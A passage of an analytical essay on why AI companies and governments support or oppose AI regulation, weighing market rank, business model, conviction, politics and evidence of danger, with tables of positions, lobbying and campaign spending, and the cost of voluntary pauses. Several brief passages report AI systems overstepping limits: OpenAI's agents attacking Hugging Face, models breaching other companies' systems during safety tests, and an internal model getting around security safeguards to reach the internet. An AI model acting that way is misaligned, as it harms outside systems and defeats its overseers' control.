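| SB 1047, August 2024 | Oppose (L) | Neutral (L) | Oppose (L) | Oppose (L) | Support (T) | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Overriding state laws, mid-2025 | Support (L) | Oppose (L) | Support (L) | Support (T) | Unknown (T) | Not counted | Not counted |
| EU code, July 2025 | Support (L) | Support (L) | Support (L) | Oppose (T) | Support (L) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
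| SB 53, September 2025 | Unknown (L) | Support (L) | Unknown (L) | Unknown (T) | Unknown (T) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Support (L) | Support (L) | Unknown (L) | Unknown (T) | Unknown (T) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Illinois SB 315, mid-2026 | Support (L) | Unknown (L) | Unknown (L) | Unknown (T) | Unknown (T) | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Massachusetts bill, August 2026 | Oppose (L) | Support (L) | Oppose (L) | Unknown (T) | Unknown (T) | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
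| Four federal bills, June–December 2026 | Unknown (L) | Unknown (L) | Unknown (L) | Unknown (T) | Unknown (T) | None | None |

The totals are:

Prediction 1: 0 + 5 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 10 hits out of 16

Prediction 4: 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 6 hits out of 16

Prediction 1 looks better, but in seven of the ten cases it gets right, the companies gave up little by taking that position. Five of the seven are responses to the EU code, which implements a law that applied whether or not a company signed the code. In the other two, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act after the governor had signed it. Without the code and the RAISE Act, prediction 1 is right in three cases out of nine and prediction 4 in five out of nine. Two of prediction 1's three are Anthropic's, and among the other companies it is right in one case out of seven.

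Leaders above the threshold took 14 of the 16 positions. For them, the two predictions contradict each other, so one must be wrong every time. The other two positions came from trailing developers, xAI on SB 1047 and Meta on the EU code, and neither company is small. The count therefore provides very little evidence about whether small rivals oppose fixed costs.

The start-ups that fought SB 1047 are better evidence on that point, but they don't fit either prediction well. The bill exempted them, so they had no fixed cost to fear, and prediction 4 implies they should have tolerated it. The AI Alliance argued that burdens on open-source developers would limit start-ups' access to advanced models. On this account, the start-ups were defending the developers who supplied their models, a motive that isn't part of either prediction.

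Some of the judgements behind the table are debatable. If OpenAI's letter on SB 53 and the trade groups' campaign against the RAISE Act counted as opposition from OpenAI and Meta, the totals would be 11 out of 18 for prediction 1 and 8 out of 18 for prediction 4. The trade groups' positions are hard to interpret because each group represents many members, and a company can let a group oppose a bill that the company would rather not oppose under its own name. The 16 positions are also not independent, since nine of them come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

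Changes of rank are more informative than the totals. Neither Meta nor xAI changed sides when its rank changed. Meta opposed SB 1047 while it was leading and refused to sign the EU code a year later, when it was trailing. Musk supported SB 1047 while xAI trailed, and xAI signed the code's safety chapter during its brief spell near the top. OpenAI's rank stayed much the same in 2026, but it changed sides, backing outside audits in Illinois in May and opposing outside evaluators in Massachusetts by August.

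## Market position, business model or ideology

Meta kept opposing binding rules while its rank fell and recovered, and OpenAI changed its position twice while staying at or near the top, so rank alone cannot explain either company's position. The usual alternative explanations are that companies defend the way they make money, or that their leaders act on their beliefs about AI.

Each explanation can be tested against events. If rank drives a company's stance, the stance should change whenever its rank does, always in the same direction, and at no other time. If business model drives it, companies that publish weights or sell chips should oppose licensing whether they are ahead or behind, and a company that changes its business should change its stance. If conviction drives it, the stance should survive a change of rank and hold even when it costs the company money. Surviving a change of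 rank is not enough to show conviction, because the company's commercial interest may have stayed the same.

### OpenAI before and after

OpenAI proposed licences in May 2023, but in August 2024 it opposed SB 1047, which did not require them. It was a leading developer and sold access to closed models at both dates, so neither its market position nor its business model would have predicted the change. Ideology would not have predicted it either, because Altman had argued in 2015 that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI, and nothing had happened since to make the technology look safer.

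However, some of the people with those convictions had left OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, who wrote the 2023 proposal for an international agency with Altman and Greg Brockman, resigned in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had run research on controlling superhuman AI with Sutskever, resigned the same month and complained that safety had taken second place to products. Such departures can change a company's convictions, but Altman and Brockman, who had co-written the proposal, stayed.

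OpenAI's business changed slightly in August 2025, when it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. It still endorsed outside audits in Illinois in May 2026 and asked Congress for mandatory tests in June. The release gave OpenAI a reason to sign the open-weights letter of July 2026, though the company was warning policymakers about powerful open models at about the same time. This is a weak test of whether publishing weights turns a company against regulation, because the open models were well below OpenAI's best and the company still earned its money from closed ones.

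### Anthropic before and after

Anthropic asked for less regulation as its rank rose between 2023 and 2025, and for more in 2026, when it had caught up with OpenAI. Neither the claim that rising companies want more regulation nor the claim that they want less fits both changes.

Anthropic's business model stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain either change in what the company asked for. Conviction explains why Anthropic never joined the opponents of regulation, but since that conviction was constant, it can explain the changes only if something else changed too. Amodei's explanation is that the science of testing was immature and the politics were unfavourable.

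Anthropic's retreat was also less complete than its emphasis on disclosure suggests. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, one of those examined in *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), Anthropic wrote that developers should have to test for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI posed them. The duty was conditional, but most of Anthropic's competitors were asking the same officials for relief.

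### Meta before and after

Meta is the best test of the business-model explanation because its rank and product have both changed. Fortune (2023) reported that the White House left Zuckerberg out of a May 2023 meeting for companies "currently leading" in AI. Meta's rank has since risen, fallen and recovered, but the company has opposed binding limits on models throughout.

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first AI model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. A licensing requirement for frontier models would then have affected Meta's best product much as it would OpenAI's. Zuckerberg still argued in August against any policy that delayed American releases, and in September against a coordinated slowdown. If Meta had opposed licensing mainly to protect open weights, its opposition should have softened.

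The business-model explanation can be partly defended. Meta had signalled as early as April that it would resume publishing some weights, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), so it may have considered itself an open developer throughout. But its argument in September had little to do with openness. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg thought every developer already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely.

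Zuckerberg's scepticism is older than Meta's language models. In July 2017, after Musk had urged American governors to regulate AI, Zuckerberg called people who spread doomsday scenarios about it "pretty irresponsible". That is good evidence that he believes the dangers are exaggerated. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, is more doubtful of his convictions, noting that he promised stricter policing of Facebook in 2018 and was defending free expression against such policing a year later. He has been more consistent on AI than Altman, but opposing regulation has never clearly conflicted with Meta's interests, so he hasn't had to choose between those interests and his beliefs.

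### Companies of the same rank

In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic scored within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index, and both sold access to closed models. But they took opposite sides on the Massachusetts bill and on whether officials should be able to block a release. Their similar rank cannot explain this disagreement, and business model explains it only if we consider who their customers are. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, and a bank may value a reputation for caution more than someone using ChatGPT at home does.

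The companies' origins are a simpler explanation. People who left OpenAI, partly over disagreements about safety, founded Anthropic in 2021, and Leike joined them in 2024. Researchers who worry about AI can keep moving to the company that shares their worries, which would widen the difference between the two companies even if neither chief executive changed his mind.

Meta and xAI are another useful comparison because they were one point apart that August, both kept their best models closed, and each had a founder in control and another large business to fund it. In September Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown and Zuckerberg rejected it, which was predictable from what the two men said in July 2017. Musk gave up little by endorsing the call, though, since he made no promises.

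The best evidence for the business-model explanation comes from companies that share a business model but differ widely in rank. IBM has never been near the frontier and Mistral has fallen far behind it, but both publish their models' weights and have argued for regulating the uses of AI instead of the models. Nvidia sells chips to leading and trailing developers alike and opposes limits on those sales.

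Some companies are exceptions. xAI published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, five months before Musk endorsed SB 1047. Microsoft makes money whether customers run open or closed models in its cloud. It has kept its 2023 proposal for licences, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained in July 2026 that companies faced "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and could not plan. Microsoft may value predictable rules more than light ones because its customers are mostly other businesses.

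### The political climate in Washington

Companies also adjust their positions to suit the government in power. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) observed that the recurring themes in companies' March 2025 submissions matched the new administration's pro-industry stance. This adjustment best explains OpenAI's request that month for relief from state laws. It cannot explain OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, which the company sent while Biden was president and more than two months before the 2024 election.

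The administration's attitude may also have made it easier for OpenAI to support regulation again. In May 2026 the White House reportedly gave the company approval to back state AI rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If so, OpenAI's endorsement of audits in Illinois that month carried less political risk than it seemed to. Many of Trump's supporters also favoured regulation, as Kahn (2026) noted in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

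The political climate is hard to treat as an independent cause because the companies help to create it. *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) describes a mid-August call in which Zuckerberg raised concerns with Trump about a proposed national regulator. The options were an industry-funded body like FINRA and a voluntary scheme like Hollywood's film ratings. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) says that Trump placed the call and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan, only to appoint people who shared his light-touch approach. According to Yank-Jacobs, Zuckerberg also wrote the safety accord that the companies signed at the White House in September.

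The political climate explains little about the companies whose positions stayed the same. Meta opposed binding rules under both Biden and Trump. Anthropic opposed the moratorium on state AI laws proposed in 2025, when most of the industry's largest companies wanted Congress to override those laws.

### Lawsuits and staff

A company that fears lawsuits might accept regulation in return for legal protection. OpenAI came close to proposing this trade in 2025, when it offered voluntary tests. But in June 2026 it opposed blanket protection, and Amodei's November principles also left developers open to lawsuits. Fear of liability therefore plausibly explains some of the requests made in 2025, but it does not explain the later ones well.

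In September, Zuckerberg argued against new rules by writing that AI companies already faced "significant liability" if their models caused harm. This argument is stronger for the closed models Meta now sells than for the open ones it publishes, because liability for retrained copies is harder to assign. Meta had also opposed SB 1047, which would have made it easier for courts to hold developers accountable.

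Staff can pressure their employers because good AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs. In 2024 some employees at OpenAI and Google publicly supported SB 1047, but both companies opposed it anyway. In July 2026 OpenAI backed the petition by AI workers to pace frontier AI development. Meta didn't change its position, although its vice president of AI research had signed the petition. Researchers seem to have more influence over which petitions a company endorses than over which bills it accepts.

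### New evidence of danger

Several developers with different market positions and business models asked for stricter rules in the summer of 2026. A shared cause explains this better than their differences do, and the obvious candidate is the behaviour of the models. Amodei cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in June. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the White House called the companies in to discuss a framework for reviewing models before release. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) linked the meeting to that series of incidents.

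The July attack can explain only part of OpenAI's position. It made Altman more urgent, but he had already changed direction. Before the attack, OpenAI had endorsed audits, asked for mandatory tests and suggested a body to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI also opposed the Massachusetts bill after the attack, although the bill's evaluators would have looked for dangerous abilities of the kind involved in the attack.

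Meta received similar evidence and drew a different conclusion. Nolan (2026) reported that in the first week of August Meta became the third large developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety tests. Zuckerberg published his case against delaying releases days later. New evidence probably moved people who already thought AI might be dangerous, and had much less effect on people who thought the danger was exaggerated. Evidence therefore complements conviction as an explanation more than it competes with it.

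### Studies of what companies tell governments

The largest study of company positions covers the 10,068 comments that the White House received on its AI action plan in early 2025. Carvão and colleagues read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to sort the full set into six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" and "safety advocate". They concluded that the industry was "far from monolithic". Older companies that sell to businesses, such as IBM and Microsoft, mostly talked about trust and responsible use. OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and the venture capital firms mostly wanted speed and light regulation. The main exception was Anthropic, which argued for safety more vocally than any other company.

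This division is consistent with IBM and Microsoft acting on their business models and Anthropic on conviction, and it doesn't follow market rank. But the labels describe how companies argue more than which rules they accept. IBM was classed as a responsible-AI advocate even though it preferred voluntary assessments to mandatory outside audits. In a trial, two language models agreed on the outlook only about 85% of the time. Only 16 comments came from large technology companies. Carvão is a former IBM executive, a possible source of bias where the findings favor IBM.

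*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) analysed 505 submissions to the European Commission's 2020 consultation from companies, charities, unions and research institutes. Every type of organisation supported some mandatory requirements, but businesses worried less about AI and wanted laxer rules than the others. The difference was larger in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

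The result counts mildly against the idea that leading companies want regulation to protect their lead. If they did, we might expect businesses in countries that are strong in AI to be keener on rules, and the gap to be smaller there. The evidence is only mild because the consultation came before ChatGPT, concerned the uses of AI more than frontier models, and measured the strength of countries, not companies.

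Research on regulatory capture also finds more pressure for weak rules than for burdensome ones. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts, who mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, found 249 examples of capture in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. Because the study was designed to find capture, its count does not measure how often companies sincerely supported rules.

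Two other studies examined American consultations. Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts?*, compared the topics in the submissions with those in the finished action plan and found that the plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, and a civil society comment of the same length about nine, even though companies know more than anyone else about their own models. Tran and colleagues did not record whether each comment supported or opposed regulation.

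None of these studies compares a developer's stance with its capability at the time, so the test of rank still depends on individual cases.

### How much each explanation covers

The table applies the five main explanations to ten cases. "Partly" means an explanation accounts for some of the stance or its timing. An explanation fails if it predicts a change where a company's position stayed the same.

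| Case | Rank | Business model | Conviction | Politics in Washington | New evidence of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opposes SB 1047, 2024 | No | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI seeks relief from state laws, 2025 | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI backs audits and mandatory tests, May–June 2026 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| OpenAI opposes the Massachusetts bill, August 2026 | No | No | No | No | No |
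| Anthropic asks for less, 2023–2025 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Anthropic asks for more, 2026 | Yes | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Meta opposes rules as its rank changes, 2023–2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta still opposes them after closing its best models, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Google designs a regulator, 2026 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Musk supports limits as xAI catches up, 2023–2025 | No | No | Yes | No | No |

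Conviction fully covers three cases and partly covers two, the most of any explanation that concerns the companies themselves. Rank covers two, both of which are also covered by new evidence of danger. Business model covers only one, but the table understates its importance, because most of the cases are changes of stance and a business model usually stays the same. It is better at explaining why IBM, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz have opposed licensing all along.

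The five explanations don't account for two cases, and in both OpenAI opposed a specific bill after supporting a similar or stricter idea. In 2023 it wanted licensing, though no legislator had drafted a bill for it, and in 2024 it opposed a milder bill that was close to passing. In 2026 it accepted mandatory federal tests, then resisted outside evaluators in Massachusetts. OpenAI may like rules less as they become more likely to bind it. Anthropic showed a weaker form of the same tendency when it asked for changes to SB 1047, and again when its draft bill of October 2026 fell short of Amodei's proposals. The main exception is Illinois, where OpenAI endorsed fairly light audits before they became law.

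## Do companies pay for the restraint they ask for?

A company gives up almost nothing by asking for regulation if it expects no law to follow. Spending money or giving up progress is better evidence of what it wants. A donation shows how much a company wants a result but not why. Stopping the training of a model gives some evidence of motive, because a company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would be reluctant to give up some of its own lead.

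### Lobbying

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI asked legislators to drop an amendment to the AI Act that would have put the high-risk duties on systems whose text or images people might mistake for human work, and to rely on labelling instead. Time magazine, which obtained the paper through freedom of information requests, reported in June 2023 that several changes OpenAI had suggested were in the text the European Parliament had just approved.

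At a hearing, Altman asked the US Senate to require licences for AI. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat two days later.

These positions can be reconciled, because Altman wanted licences for very capable models, while the amendment would have covered products OpenAI was already selling. But nobody had drafted the licensing rules he asked for, and the AI Act was already before the European Parliament.

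Google spent about $6.5 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta spent more than any of them. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, put Meta's spending at nearly $6 million from April to June alone, and *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported $5.9 million for the next quarter.

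The newer companies are catching up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent 61% more on lobbying in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. These sums are still small for them. Anthropic spent about as much on lobbying in half a year as it pays SpaceX for two hours of computing power.

The totals also don't show which side a company took. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's topics, but a company can lobby to raise safety standards or to lower them.

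### Campaign money

Campaign money is easier to interpret because the groups that spend it are open about what they want. Most of it went through super PACs, American committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot donate to candidates.

Leading the Future, the largest network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants candidates to support light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how the network's money also serves as a threat to legislators who sponsor state AI rules.

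Brockman's donations are personal, but they make OpenAI's position harder to interpret. In May 2026 the company endorsed Illinois's audits while Brockman, its president, was funding a campaign against state AI laws. The two aims overlap in that OpenAI hoped matching state laws would lead to a national standard that replaced them.

Meta set up its own committees for state politics. In September 2025 it put "tens of millions" of dollars into the American Technology Excellence Project, which opposes policies that Meta considers harmful to AI development, according to Fast Company Middle East. It had already created a committee to support tech-friendly candidates in California. Meta's donations are more consistent with Zuckerberg's public statements than Brockman's are with OpenAI's.

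Anthropic backed the other side, promising a total of $40 million by July 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for government safeguards on AI. The related super PAC network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred its money from being spent on elections, though Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a group's other work can leave more of its remaining money for campaigns.

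The $40 million is about a day's rent to SpaceX. In politics it is a large sum, about half of the $79 million that all AI super PACs spent on races for Congress in the 2026 elections. (That total leaves out state races, where Meta's committees operate.)

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the winner was not an opponent of regulation.

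After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future's largest spending on such a race was $4.8 million for the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost on 3 November. Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs went to losing candidates. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but Leading the Future still has just over $20 million.

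None of this spending restrained anyone's AI development. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and Anthropic could more easily afford to comply with the rules Public First wants than a smaller rival could. The donations therefore confirm which side each donor is on, but not whether the donor is acting on principle, like Yandle's Baptists, or for profit, like his bootleggers.

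### Promises to stop, and actual stops

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The policy sorted models into safety levels and required certain protections for each. If Anthropic was about to reach a level without those protections, it had to stop, even if its competitors carried on. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

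Anthropic revised the promise in February 2026 so that it has to delay development only if it has a significant lead, and only until it either has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe or no longer has that lead. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead.

Under these terms, a small lead allows only a short delay. In August 2026 Anthropic was nearly tied with OpenAI, leading by 0.8 ECI points, or about three weeks of progress at the frontier's usual pace. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous writer CA23 similarly expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead to use when it most needs one.

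OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained access to the internet. A company has to fix a breach like that whether or not it believes in slowing down, so the September pause is only moderate evidence that OpenAI will give up progress for safety.

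Amodei said Anthropic had no such incident when it put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wants to use the delay of six weeks or more to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, which is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.

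Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, though it can use it for safety work. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls the steps experiments, so the company can end them at any time.

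### What the limits cost

The ECI gives a rough way to compare these limits. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a developer that stops completely for a week falls about 0.27 points behind where it would have been.

| Limit | Length | Progress lost if all work stopped |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | 14 days | 0.5 points |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 points |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 42 days | At least 1.6 points |
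| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days per model | 0.5 points per model |
| The waiting period Anthropic wants in law | 60–90 days per model | 2.3–3.5 points per model |

The true losses are probably lower than the table's figures, because some work continued in each case. OpenAI's August pause covered only part of its reinforcement learning, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that Anthropic's delay does not cover the rest of its research and development. But Amodei says that progress has sped up a great deal since the summer, and if its pace has doubled, the figures in the table should be doubled too.

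Anthropic's six-week delay is the most expensive of the voluntary limits and about twice as long as the company's lead in August. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $1.7 billion in chip rent over those six weeks, but little of that is wasted, since it can use the chips to serve customers and do other research. The stop on new releases might cost it more in lost sales, depending on how long the filters take.

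Investors did not seem to mind, as Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests that a reputation for caution may be valuable to the company's owners, which would make the delay less of a sacrifice. But Anthropic could not have been sure investors would react this way. Even as he continues his criticism of the leaked bill in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with sometimes making substantial sacrifices to do good things.

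### Fourteen days or sixty

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Häggström writes that 14 days is so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. If there are six more generations of models, as he assumes, the waits would add up to 84 days. After Amodei's September essay, Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 50. He now thinks he should have written 85 rather than 50.

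His estimate is generous to Anthropic because it assumes that all progress stops during each wait. Gould and Bostock allow for continued research and estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. If the delay is proportional to the length of the wait, a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by about a month, but only if every leading developer waited.

Häggström's main objection is moral. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or prevent that, whatever its competitors do. He wants Anthropic and OpenAI to stop unilaterally and use the occasion to raise awareness of the danger.

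Amodei rejects the premise because he thinks AI can be built safely. He also counts on Anthropic's example, including its published safety methods, to make its competitors more careful. A company that stopped would soon lose that influence, and a less careful rival could catch up, as in Gan's scenario.

This is a good answer to the demand for a complete stop, provided that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals. It is less convincing about the length of the wait. Anthropic can sell a new model while it waits, so it would not immediately lose customers by waiting a third or fourth week. But Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait could eventually put it about four months behind if OpenAI did not wait too. Anthropic would then have to influence the industry from well behind the leader, which Amodei says is possible but harder.

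The two men also disagree about how a leading developer's voluntary shutdown, which nobody has tried, would affect everyone else. It could achieve more than years of good example if it alarmed governments into acting, but if they did not act, Anthropic would have given up its position for very little.

### Wanting a rule without going first

A company can sincerely want a rule that it will not follow alone, much as a person can vote for higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money. Suppose two equal developers are each considering a two-month delay. Each delay makes a disaster less likely, which is worth 4 to each company, because a disaster would hurt both whoever caused it. A company that delays alone also loses 10 in sales and position, so it ends up 6 worse off. If both delay, neither loses ground and each gains 8. With these numbers, each company should refuse to delay alone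 but welcome a law that makes both delay.

A company that sincerely wants a law but fears falling behind and a company that doesn't want one can both call for a law while refusing to limit themselves first, so they are hard to tell apart until a law is close to passing. Fear of falling behind is then no reason to oppose a rule that binds a company's rivals equally. The AI Act applies to every developer that sells in Europe, and the Massachusetts plan would cover OpenAI and its main American competitors. OpenAI may have had good objections to the details of both, but it could not claim that either would have made it slow down alone.

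The argument also doesn't justify refusing steps that would do little to weaken a company's competitive position, such as letting in outside evaluators. A developer could also promise to wait 60 days once its main rivals did the same. The promise wouldn't put it at a disadvantage if they refused, although competitors who negotiated such a promise might need protection from antitrust law.

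## Does a state's rank predict its stance?

A government, like a competing developer, may refuse to restrain itself alone but welcome a rule that also binds its rival. No government has yet offered the others a binding treaty on AI development, so the closest test is whether each accepted or refused a handful of weaker texts.

### Declarations and votes

| Text | United States | China | European Union | Overall support |
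|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | 28 countries and the EU |
| Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | About 60 countries |
| UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue, August 2025 | Let it pass | Accepted | Members accepted | Adopted without a vote |
| UN vote to appoint the panel, February 2026 | Against | For | Members for | 117 to 2 |
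| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | 86 countries and two organisations |
| UN dialogue in Geneva, July 2026 | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | Nothing to sign | None recorded |

None of these texts limits how capable a model may become, how much compute a developer may use or how fast anyone may improve AI.

At Bletchley Park in England, governments signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together but left each country to choose its own policies. This allowed both the United States and China to sign, only two weeks after the United States had extended its chip controls.

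The United States, the leading state, and Britain, a trailing one, both refused to sign the declaration in Paris, but for nearly opposite reasons. The Trump administration saw regulation as a threat to the industry. The British government thought the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

The UN panel's 40 experts report on the evidence but may not prescribe policy. The UN dialogue covers only civilian AI. American diplomats let the resolution creating both bodies pass in August 2025, but six months later the United States voted against appointing the experts, joined only by Paraguay. The panel could not have slowed any American developer, so the United States was objecting to the UN's role.

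The following week the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which contains only voluntary commitments. At the same summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios repeated that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

In Geneva that July, governments made speeches instead of negotiating commitments. China's ambassador, Jia Guide, promoted Xi Jinping's 2023 initiative and said he hoped the dialogue would narrow the divide between countries, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

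Rank does not explain the American record well. The United States was ahead of China on all these dates, and its lead barely changed between Bletchley and Paris, while a new president took office.

### What the predictions get right

Prediction 5 is that a leading state refuses limits it cannot verify in other states. The United States has accepted no limit on its own development. In Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump again opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But nobody has offered him a limit with inspections, so his refusals do not show that verification is the obstacle.

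Under the same prediction, a leader becomes more open to mutual limits as its lead shrinks. Kimi K3 brought China to within four to five months of the frontier in July 2026, and in September Trump agreed to regular talks on AI, though not to limits. But OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face that July, which gave both governments a reason to talk that was unrelated to the gap.

Prediction 2, that the leader wants a freeze and those behind oppose it, is half right. China rejected the slowdown American executives proposed. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages", which is the reason the prediction would suggest. But the US government has not asked for a freeze, even though one would keep the US ahead. It may doubt that anyone could enforce a freeze in China, or expect to gain more by racing.

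China is harder to reconcile with prediction 3, that those behind want a cap at the present frontier. A trailing power has asked for such a limit before. In June 1946 the Soviet Union, which had no atomic bomb, proposed that all countries stop making atomic weapons and destroy those they had. Days earlier the United States, the only country with any, had offered to give up its bombs, but only once an international inspection system was working. China has proposed nothing comparable for AI, even though it had little to lose by asking and a refusal would have embarrassed the United States.

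One possible reason is that a cap on models alone would leave the United States with its advantage in chips. Even if both countries had equally good models, the one with more chips could run more copies of them for research, business or hacking. This would explain why Chinese officials complain so much more about chips than about American models, but not why they haven't asked for both a cap and chips.

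China may also expect to overtake the United States, in which case a cap would hold it back. An Alibaba executive's claim that China was only 100 days behind suggests some people in the industry are that confident. Asking for a cap would also mean accepting foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres and conceding that outsiders have the right to limit a country's development, after China had spent three years telling poorer countries that outsiders have no such right.

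The simplest explanation is that Chinese leaders want AI for economic growth and do not fear it enough to want everyone to stop. The minister of state security left loss of control off his list of six risks. A government with those priorities would still lose something under a cap, even if it had caught up with its rival.

The European Union trails both countries, yet it passed the AI Act, which binds its own developers as well as foreign ones. This does not follow from the predictions. The EU's large market explains the Act better than its rank does, because foreign developers will accept a good deal of regulation to keep their European customers. Most of the models above the Act's higher threshold are foreign, as we would expect if a trailing power wanted to burden the leaders, but the law also covers Mistral and sets no cap that would help the company catch up.

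South Korea and Japan also trail but made opposite choices. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes safety duties on models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which probably no Korean model has reached. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no penalties.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

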